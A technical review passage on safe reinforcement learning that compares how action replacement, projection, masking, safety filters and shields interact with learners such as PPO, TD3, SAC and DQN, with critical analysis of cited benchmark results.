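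Krasowski and colleagues give two practical reasons why projection did worse. First, it moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe range, which often leaves a smaller safe range at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the safe range is very small. Second, small numerical errors can leave the projection problem without a solution, and the layer then needs a backup, such as the failsafe controller.

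### The ranking changes with the learner

The appendix reports how each trained agent did in 30 test episodes. Scores differed little on the pendulum, where nearly every combination scored between −0.06 and −0.15, and differed more clearly on the drone. The table shows the average test reward when the learner credits each outcome to the action it proposed. Values closer to zero are better.

| Learner | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
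|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

Projection, masking and replacement rank in a different order for each of these four learners. Projection is best for continuous PPO, masking is best for TD3, and replacement is best for the other two. SAC also did better with replacement (−0.15) than with projection (−0.20). Replacement never comes last, so it is a reasonable default. It beats projection by about 0.06 on average over all five learners, but discrete PPO accounts for three quarters of that lead.

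All of these rankings are uncertain. The standard deviation across episodes was 0.16 for discrete PPO with replacement, which is larger than the average, and it was just as large for DQN with masking. The evidence is too weak to show which method is best for a given learner, or that replacement is best for every learner.

The effect of the replacement action can differ even between versions of the same algorithm. Continuous PPO scored higher when the failsafe controller supplied the replacement (−0.27) than with random safe actions (−0.39), while discrete PPO scored higher with random safe actions (−0.13) than with the controller (−0.34).

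The learners differed most in how much they gained from having a layer. Without one, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC scored between −0.86 and −0.90 in the test episodes, with violation rates of about 95%. Discrete PPO scored −0.11 without a layer and had no violations. Replacement improved TD3's reward by about 0.7 but did not improve discrete PPO's. The exact size of that gap should be treated with some caution, because TD3 learned fastest of the unprotected learners during training, which is hard to reconcile with its poor test result.

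Both tasks are also unusually easy for a safety layer. The point where the agent should balance lies in the middle of the safe set, so an agent that learns to do the task well rarely needs correcting. The layer has a model of the dynamics and a correct bound on the disturbances, and one step in its safety check takes too much computation for systems with many more dimensions. Krasowski and colleagues expect the results to carry over to real systems, because engineers often describe a complex machine with a small model plus a disturbance term. This is a good argument for the safety check but a weaker one for the ranking of learners, because a learner on the real machine still has to cope with all of its complexity.

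### Four ways to record an override

Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways to fill in the learning tuple when the layer changes an action. Suppose the cart is in the same state as before, where accelerations from −1 to 0 are safe, and the layer turns a proposal of 0.5 into 0, which is coasting:

- Naive: record the proposal, 0.5, with the reward that coasting earned.
- Adaption penalty: record 0.5, with that reward minus a penalty for the override.
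- Safe action: record the executed action, 0, with the reward it earned.
- Both: store the adaption-penalty tuple and the safe-action tuple.

All four tuples are identical when the proposed action is already safe. Each records the next state that actually occurred. With masking, there are no actions to override, so the experiment used only the naive tuple.

In the training curves averaged over all learners, the adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions under both replacement and projection. Its reward was also higher than the average for the unprotected learners. Recording the safe action seemed to improve results under projection but worsen them under replacement.

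The results for individual learners look rather different. This table shows the drone's test reward with random replacement and the share of steps on which the layer intervened (in brackets).

| Learner | Proposal recorded (naive) | Executed action recorded (safe action) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.43 (86%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.42 (82%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.18 (7%) |
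| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) |

The choice of which action to record matters a great deal for PPO but hardly at all for the three off-policy learners. The same split appears with projection, where recording the safe action improved the off-policy learners by 0.01 to 0.04 but made the two versions of PPO worse by 0.13 and 0.10. The only two bad results on the pendulum, −1.14 and −0.52, also came from PPO with projection and the safe-action tuple.

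The penalty's effect also depends on the learner. With projection on the drone, the penalty cut the intervention rate from 46% to 2% for discrete PPO and from 12% to zero for DQN. The rates barely changed for the three learners with continuous actions, falling from 47% to 44% for PPO and from 52% to 49% for SAC, and staying at 26% for TD3.

### Why PPO can't learn from the substitute

PPO assumes that its current policy produced the actions in the batch it learns from. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the safe-action tuple's poor results to this assumption, and a small calculation shows what goes wrong.

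Suppose PPO draws its proposals for the cart from a bell curve with centre $\mu = 0.5$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$. Practically all of them are unsafe, so the layer coasts every time. At the start of an update, each recorded action $a$ pushes the centre in proportion to

$$\hat{A} \, \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\hat{A}$ is PPO's estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. If PPO records its proposals, they lie evenly on both sides of $\mu$, so the pushes cancel on average. An error in the value function that shifts every $\hat{A}$ by the same amount does no systematic harm.

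If PPO records the executed action, then $a = 0$ every time and the fraction is always −50, so nothing cancels. When the value function slightly overestimates returns, coasting does worse than predicted, so $\hat{A}$ is negative and the update moves the centre towards larger accelerations, which are even further from safe and which the layer also overrides. When the value function underestimates returns, the update moves the centre towards coasting. In both cases the policy changes because of an estimation error, not because of anything it has learned about the cart. That fits the intervention rates of over 80% in the table.

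An off-policy learner doesn't have this problem, because its critic can learn the value of coasting from any record of coasting, regardless of what chose the action. But the critic may then never learn about the unsafe actions that the actor keeps proposing, which can cause other problems.

### Many proposals, one executed action

Recording the proposed actions keeps PPO's data consistent but doesn't solve the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe, because every unsafe proposal on the cart is still replaced with coasting and earns the same reward.

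In one dimension, aliasing can remove the learning signal completely. For a proposal $u$ between −1 and 1, the projection layer executes $\Phi(u) = \min(u, 0)$. If executing action $a$ is worth $q(a) = 1 - (a + 0.5)^2$, the best action is gentle braking at −0.5, which is worth 1, while coasting at 0 is worth 0.75.

TD3 improves its actor by following the slope of the critic's estimate, changing the proposal in whichever direction raises the value. The chain rule gives

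$$\frac{d}{du}\, q(\Phi(u)) = q'(\Phi(u))\,\Phi'(u) = \begin{cases} -2(u + 0.5) & \text{if } u < 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } u > 0. \end{cases}$$

The slope is close to −1 just below zero, and the actor learns to brake. At 0.5 the slope is zero, so the actor doesn't change its proposal and the cart keeps coasting, even though braking would still be better.

With more than one action dimension, the actor usually loses only part of its learning signal. It gets no information about how far its proposal is outside the safe range, but it can still move the proposal along the edge. The loss is greater at corners, where several constraints apply at once and each can remove a direction in which the proposal could move.

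A stochastic policy partly protects a learner from aliasing. If PPO's proposals have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of them fall below zero. The layer doesn't change those, so the learner can tell from their rewards that braking is better. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the learner makes almost no such proposals and loses this signal. The harm from aliasing therefore depends on how widely the learner explores, as well as on its update rule.

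### Projection in the environment or in the policy

If a learner records its proposed actions, the projection is in effect part of its environment. The designer can instead make the projection the last step of the policy, so that the learner's update accounts for the correction.

In 2020, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad studied what each kind of learner needs to find the best policy. According to Krasowski and colleagues' summary, they found that Q-learning needs no change if it uses the naive tuple, but a policy-gradient method has to include the projection in its gradient. This is difficult for a random policy because projection moves all unsafe proposals to the edge of the safe range, and there is generally no simple formula for the resulting probabilities.

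Gros and colleagues found a way around this, which Markgraf and colleagues build on. The learner uses the probability of the action it proposed and weights it by how well the executed action turned out. Markgraf and colleagues proved that A2C, an on-policy relative of PPO, then makes the same update at every step as it would with the projection in the environment, provided both designs start from the same networks. In their experiments, the two designs also had identical returns.

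For TD3, it matters whether the projection is in the environment or in the policy. If it is in the environment, the critic learns the value of proposals. The true value is flat across unsafe proposals, as in the calculation above, but a neural network only approximates it. Its errors can leave a slope that gets the actor moving again, so a slightly wrong critic may help. If the projection is in the policy, the update includes the factor $\Phi'(u)$, which is exactly zero for every unsafe proposal on the cart, so errors in the critic cannot move the actor.

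Markgraf and colleagues also prove that both designs have the same best achievable return, so any difference in return comes from how well the algorithm learns. They trained TD3 on four tasks, with seven training runs for each setting. The policy version did slightly better on the pendulum, with a return of −10.5 against −11.5. The environment version did clearly better on the other three: −49 against −66 on a quadrotor, −34 against −51 on a course with obstacles, and −16 against −26 on managing a building's battery and heat pump. Several runs of the policy version never converged.

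Two changes can repair the policy version. One adds a term to the actor's loss that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. This term pulls unsafe proposals back to the edge of the safe range but no further. The other trains an additional critic to predict future corrections, which can pull proposals past the edge and into the range. At least one of the two always matched or outperformed the environment version with a penalty, when each method used the best of four penalty weights. The policy version took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

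Markgraf and colleagues give the most precise account of how projection interacts with a learner. Their theory covers learners that follow directly from the basic policy-gradient equations. It doesn't yet cover PPO and SAC, which they explicitly leave out, although people put these two learners behind a safety layer more often than most others.

### The same penalty, opposite effects

Krasowski and colleagues recommend a penalty for overrides where possible, since it did best on average. Markgraf and colleagues tested a penalty on TD3 and A2C with the projection in the environment. Theirs grows with the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action. These are the average returns without it and with a weight of 0.5:

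| Task | TD3, no penalty | TD3, penalty | A2C, no penalty | A2C, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −29.3 | −177.1 | −24.6 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −43.8 | −66.1 | −52.8 |
| Obstacle course | −34.2 | −32.7 | −19.5 | −41.3 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −20.0 | −14.1 | −13.9 |

On the pendulum, the penalty greatly improved A2C's performance and made TD3's much worse. This may be because, without a penalty, A2C needed about 170 corrections per episode while TD3 needed almost none, which left the penalty little to fix. On the obstacle course, the penalty made A2C's return twice as bad and left TD3's about the same. The spread between episodes is often 15 points or more, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

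Unlike the two stabilization tasks, the obstacle course always has at least one obstacle between the start and the goal, so the shortest safe path runs close to danger. A learner that avoids corrections by keeping its distance will do worse. On this course, A2C did best with no penalty, and heavier penalties made it steadily worse. At penalty weights of 1 and 2, it needed a correction on every step, so the penalty also failed to teach it to propose safe actions.

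### Thirteen versions of TD3 and SAC

In a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) tested nine versions of TD3 and four of SAC on a simulated arm and three simulated running or hopping robots. They combined the robots with different limits on the joints' torque and power, and ran ten seeds for each combination. They scored each run by its best checkpoint, so a learner that reached a good policy and then lost it still scored well.

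A simple baseline did surprisingly well. It puts the projection in the environment, leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and trains the critic on the proposed actions, which amounts to using the naive tuple. SAC with this baseline, with or without a penalty, was among the top three in most conditions. More complex methods that compute gradients through the projection took much longer and did not clearly perform better.

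Training TD3's critic on the executed actions was much less reliable. On one task with a two-legged walking robot, this method earned 856, against 3,959 for the simple baseline. On one version of the arm task, it earned −4.65, against 17.81. The two methods differed little under several other limits on the arm.

These results complicate the drone findings, where off-policy learners coped well with the safe-action tuple and TD3 with projection even did slightly better with it. Kasaura and colleagues point to a part of the problem that PPO doesn't share. To update the actor, TD3 needs the critic's slope at the proposed action. If that action is unsafe and the critic has been trained only on executed actions, the slope is an extrapolation beyond the training data. It may be good enough on one robot and disastrous on another. An off-policy learner can validly train its critic on executed actions,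 but this doesn't guarantee an accurate slope at the proposed ones.

SAC's entropy bonus requires the probability density of the actions, and projection can send a whole region of proposed actions to a single point, where the density becomes infinite. Kasaura and colleagues therefore say that building a projection into SAC's policy may not be feasible, while TD3 can use one without difficulty. If the projection is in the environment, SAC just uses the density of its proposed actions. So whether SAC can use the same layer can depend on whether the designer puts it in the policy or in the environment.

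Kasaura and colleagues also tried a correction called radial squashing, which shrinks actions smoothly towards the centre of the safe range. On an arm whose torque limit depends on its posture, it raised TD3's reward from 16.0 with the simple baseline to 17.8, but lowered SAC's from 18.2 to −2.3. The standard error over the ten seeds was below 0.5 for both SAC figures, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the drop. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a correction that works well with one learning algorithm and badly with another. They leave the cause to future work.

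### A learner that needs a different projection

All the learners so far estimate from samples how changing an action would change the reward. A learner can calculate this directly if the simulator is differentiable, meaning it can compute derivatives of its physics. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) puts safety layers around such a learner, the short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), and compares it with PPO and SAC.

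SHAC computes its update by following the effect of each action through the layer and the simulator, so the zero slope affects it directly. On the cart, a proposal of 0.5 would again get no signal. Walter and colleagues conclude that designers can't reuse the existing layers unchanged with this kind of learner. One of their changes adds the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action to the loss, as in the repair for TD3.

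They also adapted another correction, the ray mask, which pulls every action towards the centre of the safe range. Unlike the masking formula in the five-learner benchmark, it doesn't require the full range and the safe range to have the same centre. On the cart, the safe range is centred on −0.5. In the positive direction, the full range extends 1.5 from that centre and the safe range extends 0.5, so the mask divides distances by three. A proposal of 0.5 becomes about −0.17, and the slope is one third instead of zero. However, the mask also changes safe actions. A proposal to coast, which was already safe, becomes braking at about −0.33. One of their versions uses a curved mapping that changes safe actions less.

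The comparison covered a pendulum, a quadrotor and a building's energy system, with ten seeds for each setting. Without a safety layer, SHAC was best on the pendulum and the quadrotor, while PPO was worst on both but best on the energy system. With the adapted safety layers, SHAC performed at least as well as it did without one, and at least as well as the sampling-based learners.

Two choices in the design favour a good result. Although the learners had the same layers, SHAC's update took the layer into account, while PPO and SAC had to learn its effects from experience. Walter and colleagues also left runs that did not converge out of the average returns and counted them separately. The count of failed runs therefore matters as much as the return, because a learner that failed in half its runs with a layer could still have a high average return.

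## Do agents come to depend on the safety filter? PPO and SAC compared

A policy trained behind a safety filter may learn to act safely or to rely on the filter for safety. The two are hard to tell apart while the filter is on. If the policy fails its task or breaks safety rules when the filter is switched off after training, it was relying on the filter.

Hamilton and colleagues looked for dependence on the safety filter in 880 agents, half trained with PPO and half with SAC. They concluded that on-policy learners like PPO gain more from training with a filter, and also come to depend on it more often. The full results in their appendix give little support to the claim about dependence and suggest that the type of filter and the size of the penalties matter more than the learning algorithm.

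### How the test worked

The study grew out of failed attempts to reproduce earlier work. Hamilton and colleagues found three unfair practices in that work. One was restricting the starting conditions only for the safe agents. Another was letting a simulation continue after a crash, so the unprotected agents also had to learn what to do in a situation they could not recover from. The third was tuning the safe method's learning settings but leaving the ordinary learner's at a baseline.

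Their own comparison has three tasks. In the simplest, the agent keeps a pendulum within one radian of upright. The other two are versions of a spacecraft docking task, one in two dimensions and one in three. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another one and has to end up within 20 metres of it, moving at no more than 0.2 m/s. The main safety rule for docking is a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. Speeding reduces the agent's reward but doesn't end the episode, so an agent can break the limit most of the way and still dock.

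The docking agents trained with one of four filters, which differ in two respects:

- **Finding the safe set:** An explicit filter uses a formula worked out in advance. An implicit filter simulates its backup controller and checks that the resulting path stays safe.
- **Correcting the action:** A simplex filter hands control to the backup controller. A barrier-based filter makes the smallest change that keeps the system from crossing the edge of the safe set.

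A simplex filter is a kind of action replacement, and a barrier-based filter is a kind of projection. The pendulum experiments used only the implicit simplex filter.

The comparison used five training setups. Two had no filter, one with a penalty for breaking the safety rule and one without. The other three had a filter: one recorded the action the agent proposed, one recorded the proposed action and added a penalty for interventions, and one recorded the executed action. Each combination had ten seeds, and each trained agent ran 100 test episodes with the filter on and with it off.

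### PPO with the filter on and off

On the pendulum, switching the filter off usually changed almost nothing. Both learners scored between 982 and 988 out of 1,000 either way, except for PPO agents that had recorded the executed action. Those agents lasted all 200 steps with the filter on, but only 65 on average with it off. SAC agents trained on the same kind of record did as well without the filter as with it. This fits the earlier finding that PPO cannot properly learn from substituted actions. In docking, PPO agents trained this way never succeeded without the filter.

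The next table shows the share of successful dockings and the average return for agents trained using the implicit simplex filter and recording the proposed action. Each cell gives the result with the filter on, then with it off.

| Task | Penalty | PPO success | PPO return | SAC success | SAC return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 / 0.34 | 2.0 / −22.4 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.5 / −49.2 |
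| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 / 0.46 | 1.8 / −18.0 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.4 / −47.4 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 / 0.44 | −33.3 / −23.5 | 0.05 / 0.00 | −56.7 / −69.4 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 / 0.92 | 2.0 / 2.1 | 0.00 / 0.00 | −2.3 / −2.5 |

PPO's fall from 0.92 to 0.34 in 2D docking may not show that the agents came to depend on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues write that an agent can become dependent only if it trained with the filter, but PPO agents that had trained with neither a filter nor a penalty showed a similar gap when tested with the same filter. They succeeded in 0.73 of episodes with it on and 0.27 with it off.

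With the filter off, agents trained with it did slightly better than agents trained without it, so training with the filter had not made them lose a skill. Neither group had learned to keep to the speed limit, but this did not show while the filter was on. Agents trained with a speeding penalty instead of the filter did learn to keep to the limit, and they docked in 91% of episodes with the filter on and 93% with it off.

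Small differences in these results mean little. The study trained a new group of ten unfiltered PPO agents for each of the four filters, so with the filter off, the four groups are repeats of the same experiment. Yet their success rates in 2D docking were 0.47, 0.37, 0.27 and 0.20.

### SAC hardly ever docked

SAC's success rate couldn't fall much when the filter was turned off, because it was already close to zero, reaching at most 0.11 in any docking test. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the docking rewards were chosen with PPO in mind, and that this helps explain SAC's poor results. PPO's learning settings also look tuned for docking (its discount factor was 0.988633, for example), while SAC had the same round numbers on nearly every task. The comparison between PPO and SAC therefore has some of the imbalance that Hamilton and colleagues criticize in comparisons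 between safe and ordinary agents.

The results differ when measured by return instead of success. In 2D docking without a penalty, switching off the filter lowered SAC's return by about 50 points and PPO's by about 24. But SAC's episodes were more than three times as long, which gave it more time to collect speeding penalties.

The share of steps on which the agent broke the speed limit accounts for differences in episode length. The figures below, calculated from the appendix, are for agents that trained with both a filter and a penalty and then flew without the filter.

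| Task | Filter used in training | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | Explicit simplex | 0% | 6% |
| 2D docking | Implicit simplex | 36% | 65% |
| 2D docking | Explicit barrier | 39% | 66% |
| 2D docking | Implicit barrier | 43% | 64% |
| 3D docking | Explicit simplex | 0% | 4% |
| 3D docking | Implicit simplex | 0% | 3% |
| 3D docking | Explicit barrier | 1% | 29% |
| 3D docking | Implicit barrier | 88% | 78% |

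For comparison, PPO agents trained with the penalty alone broke the limit on less than 0.2% of steps in every case, and SAC agents on 1% to 4%.

By this measure, SAC depended on the filter more than PPO did in seven of eight cases, the opposite of the published conclusion. This doesn't show that off-policy learners in general depend more on the filter, because these SAC agents had mostly failed to learn the task. The study also tested only one learner from each class, so it can't separate the effect of being on-policy from the other differences between PPO and SAC.

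Much of this dependence does not show up in the success rates. PPO agents trained with the penalty and the explicit barrier filter still docked in 80% of 2D episodes with the filter turned off, but they were speeding on 39% of steps.

### A small penalty and a leaky filter

Both learners did well without a filter after training with an explicit simplex filter, and both did badly after training with any of the other three filters in 2D. The size of the penalties may explain part of this. In docking, the agent loses 0.001 in reward for each intervention, but at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. With the implicit simplex filter in 2D, the penalized PPO agents triggered about 108 interventions per episode. The resulting penalties totaled roughly 0.1, compared with a return of about 2, so the agents had little incentive to avoid interventions.

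The explicit simplex filter seems to have let some speeding through. PPO agents trained with it and without a penalty had average returns of −22.5 in 2D and −24.5 in 3D, even with the filter on. Interventions and a failed docking can't lower the return much below −3, so the rest must have come from speeding. When a filter lets speeding through, an agent trained with a penalty also receives the much larger penalty for speeding. The PPO agents trained with both this filter and a penalty learned to keep to the speed limit themselves, with about one intervention per episode in 2D and none in 3D.

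Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit simplex filter for training agents that don't depend on it. They credit the agent's freedom to explore, since the filter steps in only at the last moment. If the leak is the real cause, the filter produced independent agents partly because it was a worse filter. The pattern holds well for the simplex filters but less well for the barrier-based ones, some of which also leaked.

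The number of interventions doesn't reliably show how much an agent depends on the filter. In 2D, the explicit barrier filter intervened on 135 of 794 steps when it was switched on for PPO agents trained with the penalty alone. But with the filter off, the same agents broke the limit on about one step per episode.

### Later results with other learners

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking of PPO and SAC. Its agents choose both an action and how long to hold it before the next control update, and they earn more reward for holding it longer. A filter predicts the next state and, if that state is unsafe, switches to a backup controller.

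On a pendulum with a maximum interval of 0.4 seconds, DQN averaged 0.397 seconds between updates and SAC averaged 0.379. PPO reached about 0.09 seconds at best, less than half the 0.202 seconds of a classical control rule. It either kept updating at the shortest interval or kept triggering the filter. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the large but rare penalties, 100 for an override and 1,000 for a failure, are easier to learn from when the learner can replay old data, as DQN and SAC do.

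The paper calls its method algorithm-agnostic in principle but says that it needs off-policy learners in practice. That is, it can be attached to any learner, but not every learner performs well with it. The evidence on PPO and SAC is thin because each result comes from a single seed. The trained SAC agents triggered no interventions in tests on the pendulum, a cart-pole and a planar quadrotor, so switching the filter off would have made no difference in those episodes.

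*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) removed the filter from three agents trained to move among four obstacles. SAC agents then collided in 98.3% of episodes, while agents trained with IQL (implicit Q-learning) collided in 8.0%. Both algorithms are off-policy, so the gap can't be explained by whether learning is on-policy or off-policy.

Extra training in which the policy imitated a filtered controller sharply reduced collisions for both PPO and SAC. Without this step, both learners collided in every episode when the policies had to handle 16 agents instead of three. The training data contained no such crowded near-collisions. The extra training lowered the collision rate among 16 agents to between 2% and 13%.

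### What the theorem promises

A theorem that Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 implies that training inside a perfect filter does not reduce an agent's performance in the long run. The theorem need not contradict these results, because it assumes the safe start and perfect filter described earlier, bounded rewards, and an environment and filter that do not change over time. It also applies only if the same filter stays on after training.

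The main step of the proof is short. Let $F(s,a)$ be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$. Let $q(s,a)$ be the value of executing $a$ and then acting as well as safety permits. A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals alone, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Therefore

$$\max_{a \in A} q(s, F(s,a)) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} q(s,a),$$

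where $A$ contains all actions and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ only the safe ones. The best result that any proposal can achieve through the filter equals the best result that any safe action can achieve. Because this holds in every state, the filtered task and the original task restricted to safe policies have the same optimal value.

The theorem applies to the policy combined with the filter, not to the policy alone. Suppose the cart from earlier is in a state where the filter turns every positive acceleration into coasting, and coasting is the best safe action. An optimal policy may then propose either coasting or full acceleration, since the cart coasts in both cases. If the filter is turned off, a policy that proposes full acceleration will drive the cart off the track.

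The theorem compares a policy running with its filter to the best safe policy. The docking experiments with the filter off test what the policy learned to do without help. PPO's fall from 0.92 to 0.34 is therefore compatible with the theorem, and would be even if the filter had been perfect.

The docking results show that a filter that is far from perfect can keep agents from completing their task. In 3D, the implicit barrier filter intervened on practically every step. The three groups of PPO agents trained behind it had the same average return to four decimal places, which suggests that the actions they proposed made no difference to what the spacecraft did. These agents docked in 3% of episodes with the filter on. PPO agents trained with the penalty alone docked in 80% of episodes without this filter, breaking the speed limit on about one step per episode, but in only 3% with it on. The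 filter must have overridden many safe actions, which a perfect filter never does.

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with SAC and kept the filter on. On a task where a simulated car circles as fast as it can inside a square wall, SAC learned faster and reached a higher return with the filter that simulates ahead than with no filter. On a task of driving to a goal, the returns were about the same either way. An off-policy learner can therefore gain from training with a filter, at least where high rewards lie close to danger.

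The experiments are unfair in some of the ways described above. For the filter that relies directly on a neural network's estimate, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. They describe model capacity as identical across methods in the main text, but one baseline, a constrained learner, had 64 neurons per layer, while SAC had 256. This capacity mismatch does not affect the comparison between filtered and unfiltered SAC.

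### Adding the filter only after training

A developer can also train a policy without a filter and add one afterwards. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the policy couldn't adapt to the filter during training.

Zhang and colleagues tested it in *FAITH*. Their filter is a neural network that takes the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction. It learns to change the action as little as possible while keeping a second network's estimate of the worst future violation low. In the standard method, PPO and the filter learn together. The filter stays fixed during each policy update but changes between updates, so the theorem's condition that the filter never changes doesn't hold.

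The next table adds returns and a second task to the cart's safety rates given earlier. The middle row shows a new PPO policy trained through the finished filter. All results were measured with the filter on.

| How the PPO policy trained | Cart: return | Cart: safe episodes | Car: return | Car: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter as it developed | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
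| With the finished filter held fixed | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |
| Without the filter | −230.5 | 97.52% | 9.0 | 98.44% |

The finished filter worked almost as well with a new policy as with the one it had developed alongside. Training without the filter lowered the return by about 10 points on the cart, where the best possible return is −219.4, and by more than half on the car, which had to drive in a circle. There were only three seeds, and the car's return of 9.0 has a standard deviation of 5.2. Even so, the difference on the car is large. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's failure to adapt to the filter.

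A simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints was also trained with a safety filter to walk while avoiding protected areas. It was safe in 99.95% of episodes and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered PPO policy, which was safe in only 80%. Adding an older type of filter to the unfiltered policy matched the 99.95% safety rate but kept at most 90% of the return. This comparison isolates the effect of training less well, because the filters also differed.

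Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, kept the filter the same. They trained simulated four-legged robots to play a two-robot game in which each races to reach the other's touchdown line and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. All the policies used a multi-agent version of PPO, with five seeds each. One group trained and played with the filter. Four other groups trained without it, using penalties or other ways to discourage violations, and then played both with and without it.

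Adding the filter after training raised the share of safe episodes by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed the win rate by at most 7.4 points. The best of these policies won 53.5% of its games, compared with 76.5% for the policy trained with the filter. Wu and colleagues observed that the policies given the filter after training kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter interrupted them often.

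In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter only after training could lower the win rate. Policies that had learned safety only because violations ended their training episodes won 68.1% of games without the filter but 46.0% with it. Their share of safe episodes hardly changed, from 69.7% to 69.1%. The policy trained with the filter won 77.5% of games and was safe in 87.9% of episodes.

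## Shields for agents that cannot see the whole state

In most of the experiments so far, both the learner and the safety layer could observe the full state. A robot with a short-range camera can't see around a corner, so its shield has to assess each action from what the robot has seen and done. The largest comparison of learners with a single kind of shield used agents that see only part of the state.

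### What the original claim asks of the learner

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a shield is "independent of the intricate details of the underlying learning algorithm", but their experiments hardly test this. They ran tabular Q-learning on two grid worlds, DQN on a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest, and both Q-learning and Sarsa on a water tank task. Only the tank task had more than one learner, and those two learners differ in a single term of the update rule. Both reached an optimal policy with or without the shield, but reached it sooner with the shield. On Seaquest, the shield made no difference to DQN's performance.

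Safety doesn't depend on such tests, because the induction argument covers any source of proposed actions. But the argument that learning still converges requires the learner to receive the shield's internal state as well as the environment's.

In the water tank, where an opened valve has to stay open for three seconds, a learner that sees only the water level can't tell whether its next command to close the valve will take effect, so the same action in what looks like the same state has different results. The learner is still safe, but it faces a partially observed task, even if the tank itself is fully observed. Alshiekh and colleagues don't require the learner to see the shield's state when the latest observation already determines it.

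### Keeping track of where the agent might be

The usual model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to the ordinary model a probability $O(z \mid s)$ of making observation $z$ in state $s$. Steven Carr and three co-authors built shields for POMDPs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their shield keeps a belief support, which is the set of all states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the set $B$ becomes

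$$B' = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0 \,\}.$$

An agent moves along a corridor of cells numbered from 1, with a wall to the left of cell 1 and a trap in cell 5. Each move carries it one or two cells, and it notices nothing unless it lands in the trap. If it starts in cell 1 or 2 and moves right, it ends up in cell 2, 3 or 4. Another move to the right could end in the trap from cell 3 or 4, so the shield blocks that move even if the agent is actually in cell 2, where it would be harmless. After two moves to the left, the agent must be in cell 1 or 2 again, and the shield lets it move right.

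The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, the new belief support (the set of states the agent might be in) still leaves it a way to meet the specification. Checking each possible state separately would not be enough. Suppose the agent is in one of two rooms that look identical. In one room the left door is safe and the right door is fatal, and in the other it is the reverse. Each room has a safe action, but no action is safe in both, so the shield has to keep the agent from reaching a point where it can't tell which of the two rooms it is in.

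The shield needs no probabilities, because the specification requires the chance of reaching a bad state to be exactly zero. If an action could lead to a trap from any state the agent might be in, that chance is above zero, however unlikely the state is. The model therefore only has to list what can happen. If the aim is just to avoid bad states, the list may also include things that can't happen, as with other shields.

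The specification can also require the agent to reach a goal, but that part of the guarantee depends on the learner. The shield keeps the agent out of dead ends but can't make it reach the goal. The proof assumes a fair policy, which keeps trying every allowed action in any situation the agent keeps returning to. A policy that gives each allowed action some probability is fair, but a trained DQN that always takes its highest-valued action may not be, and could circle among the same safe cells forever.

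A shield can also keep an agent out of bad states when the agent doesn't learn. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) puts the same kind of shield around a planner, which searches ahead through possible futures. The way the shield was attached still affected performance. The planner generally got more reward when it backed out of unsafe branches during the search than when the shield pruned them beforehand.

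The main obstacle is the number of possible belief supports, which is $2^n - 1$ for a model with $n$ states. The smallest environment that Carr and colleagues tested has 37 states, and so about 137 billion possible belief supports. Their solver doesn't have to list them all, and it computed each shield in under three minutes. For larger problems, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the environment into parts, such as the quadrants of a grid, and computes a shield for each. It reports safe agents in environments about a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle.

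### The same shields around five learners

Carr and colleagues tested five learners: REINFORCE, DQN, double DQN (a variant designed to reduce DQN's overestimates), PPO and a version of SAC for discrete actions. The six environments were grids with tasks such as crossing a field of unseen traps or catching a robot before it escaped. Each learner trained with and without the shield, using either the raw observations or the belief support as input. This design separates the benefit of blocking actions from the benefit of better information.

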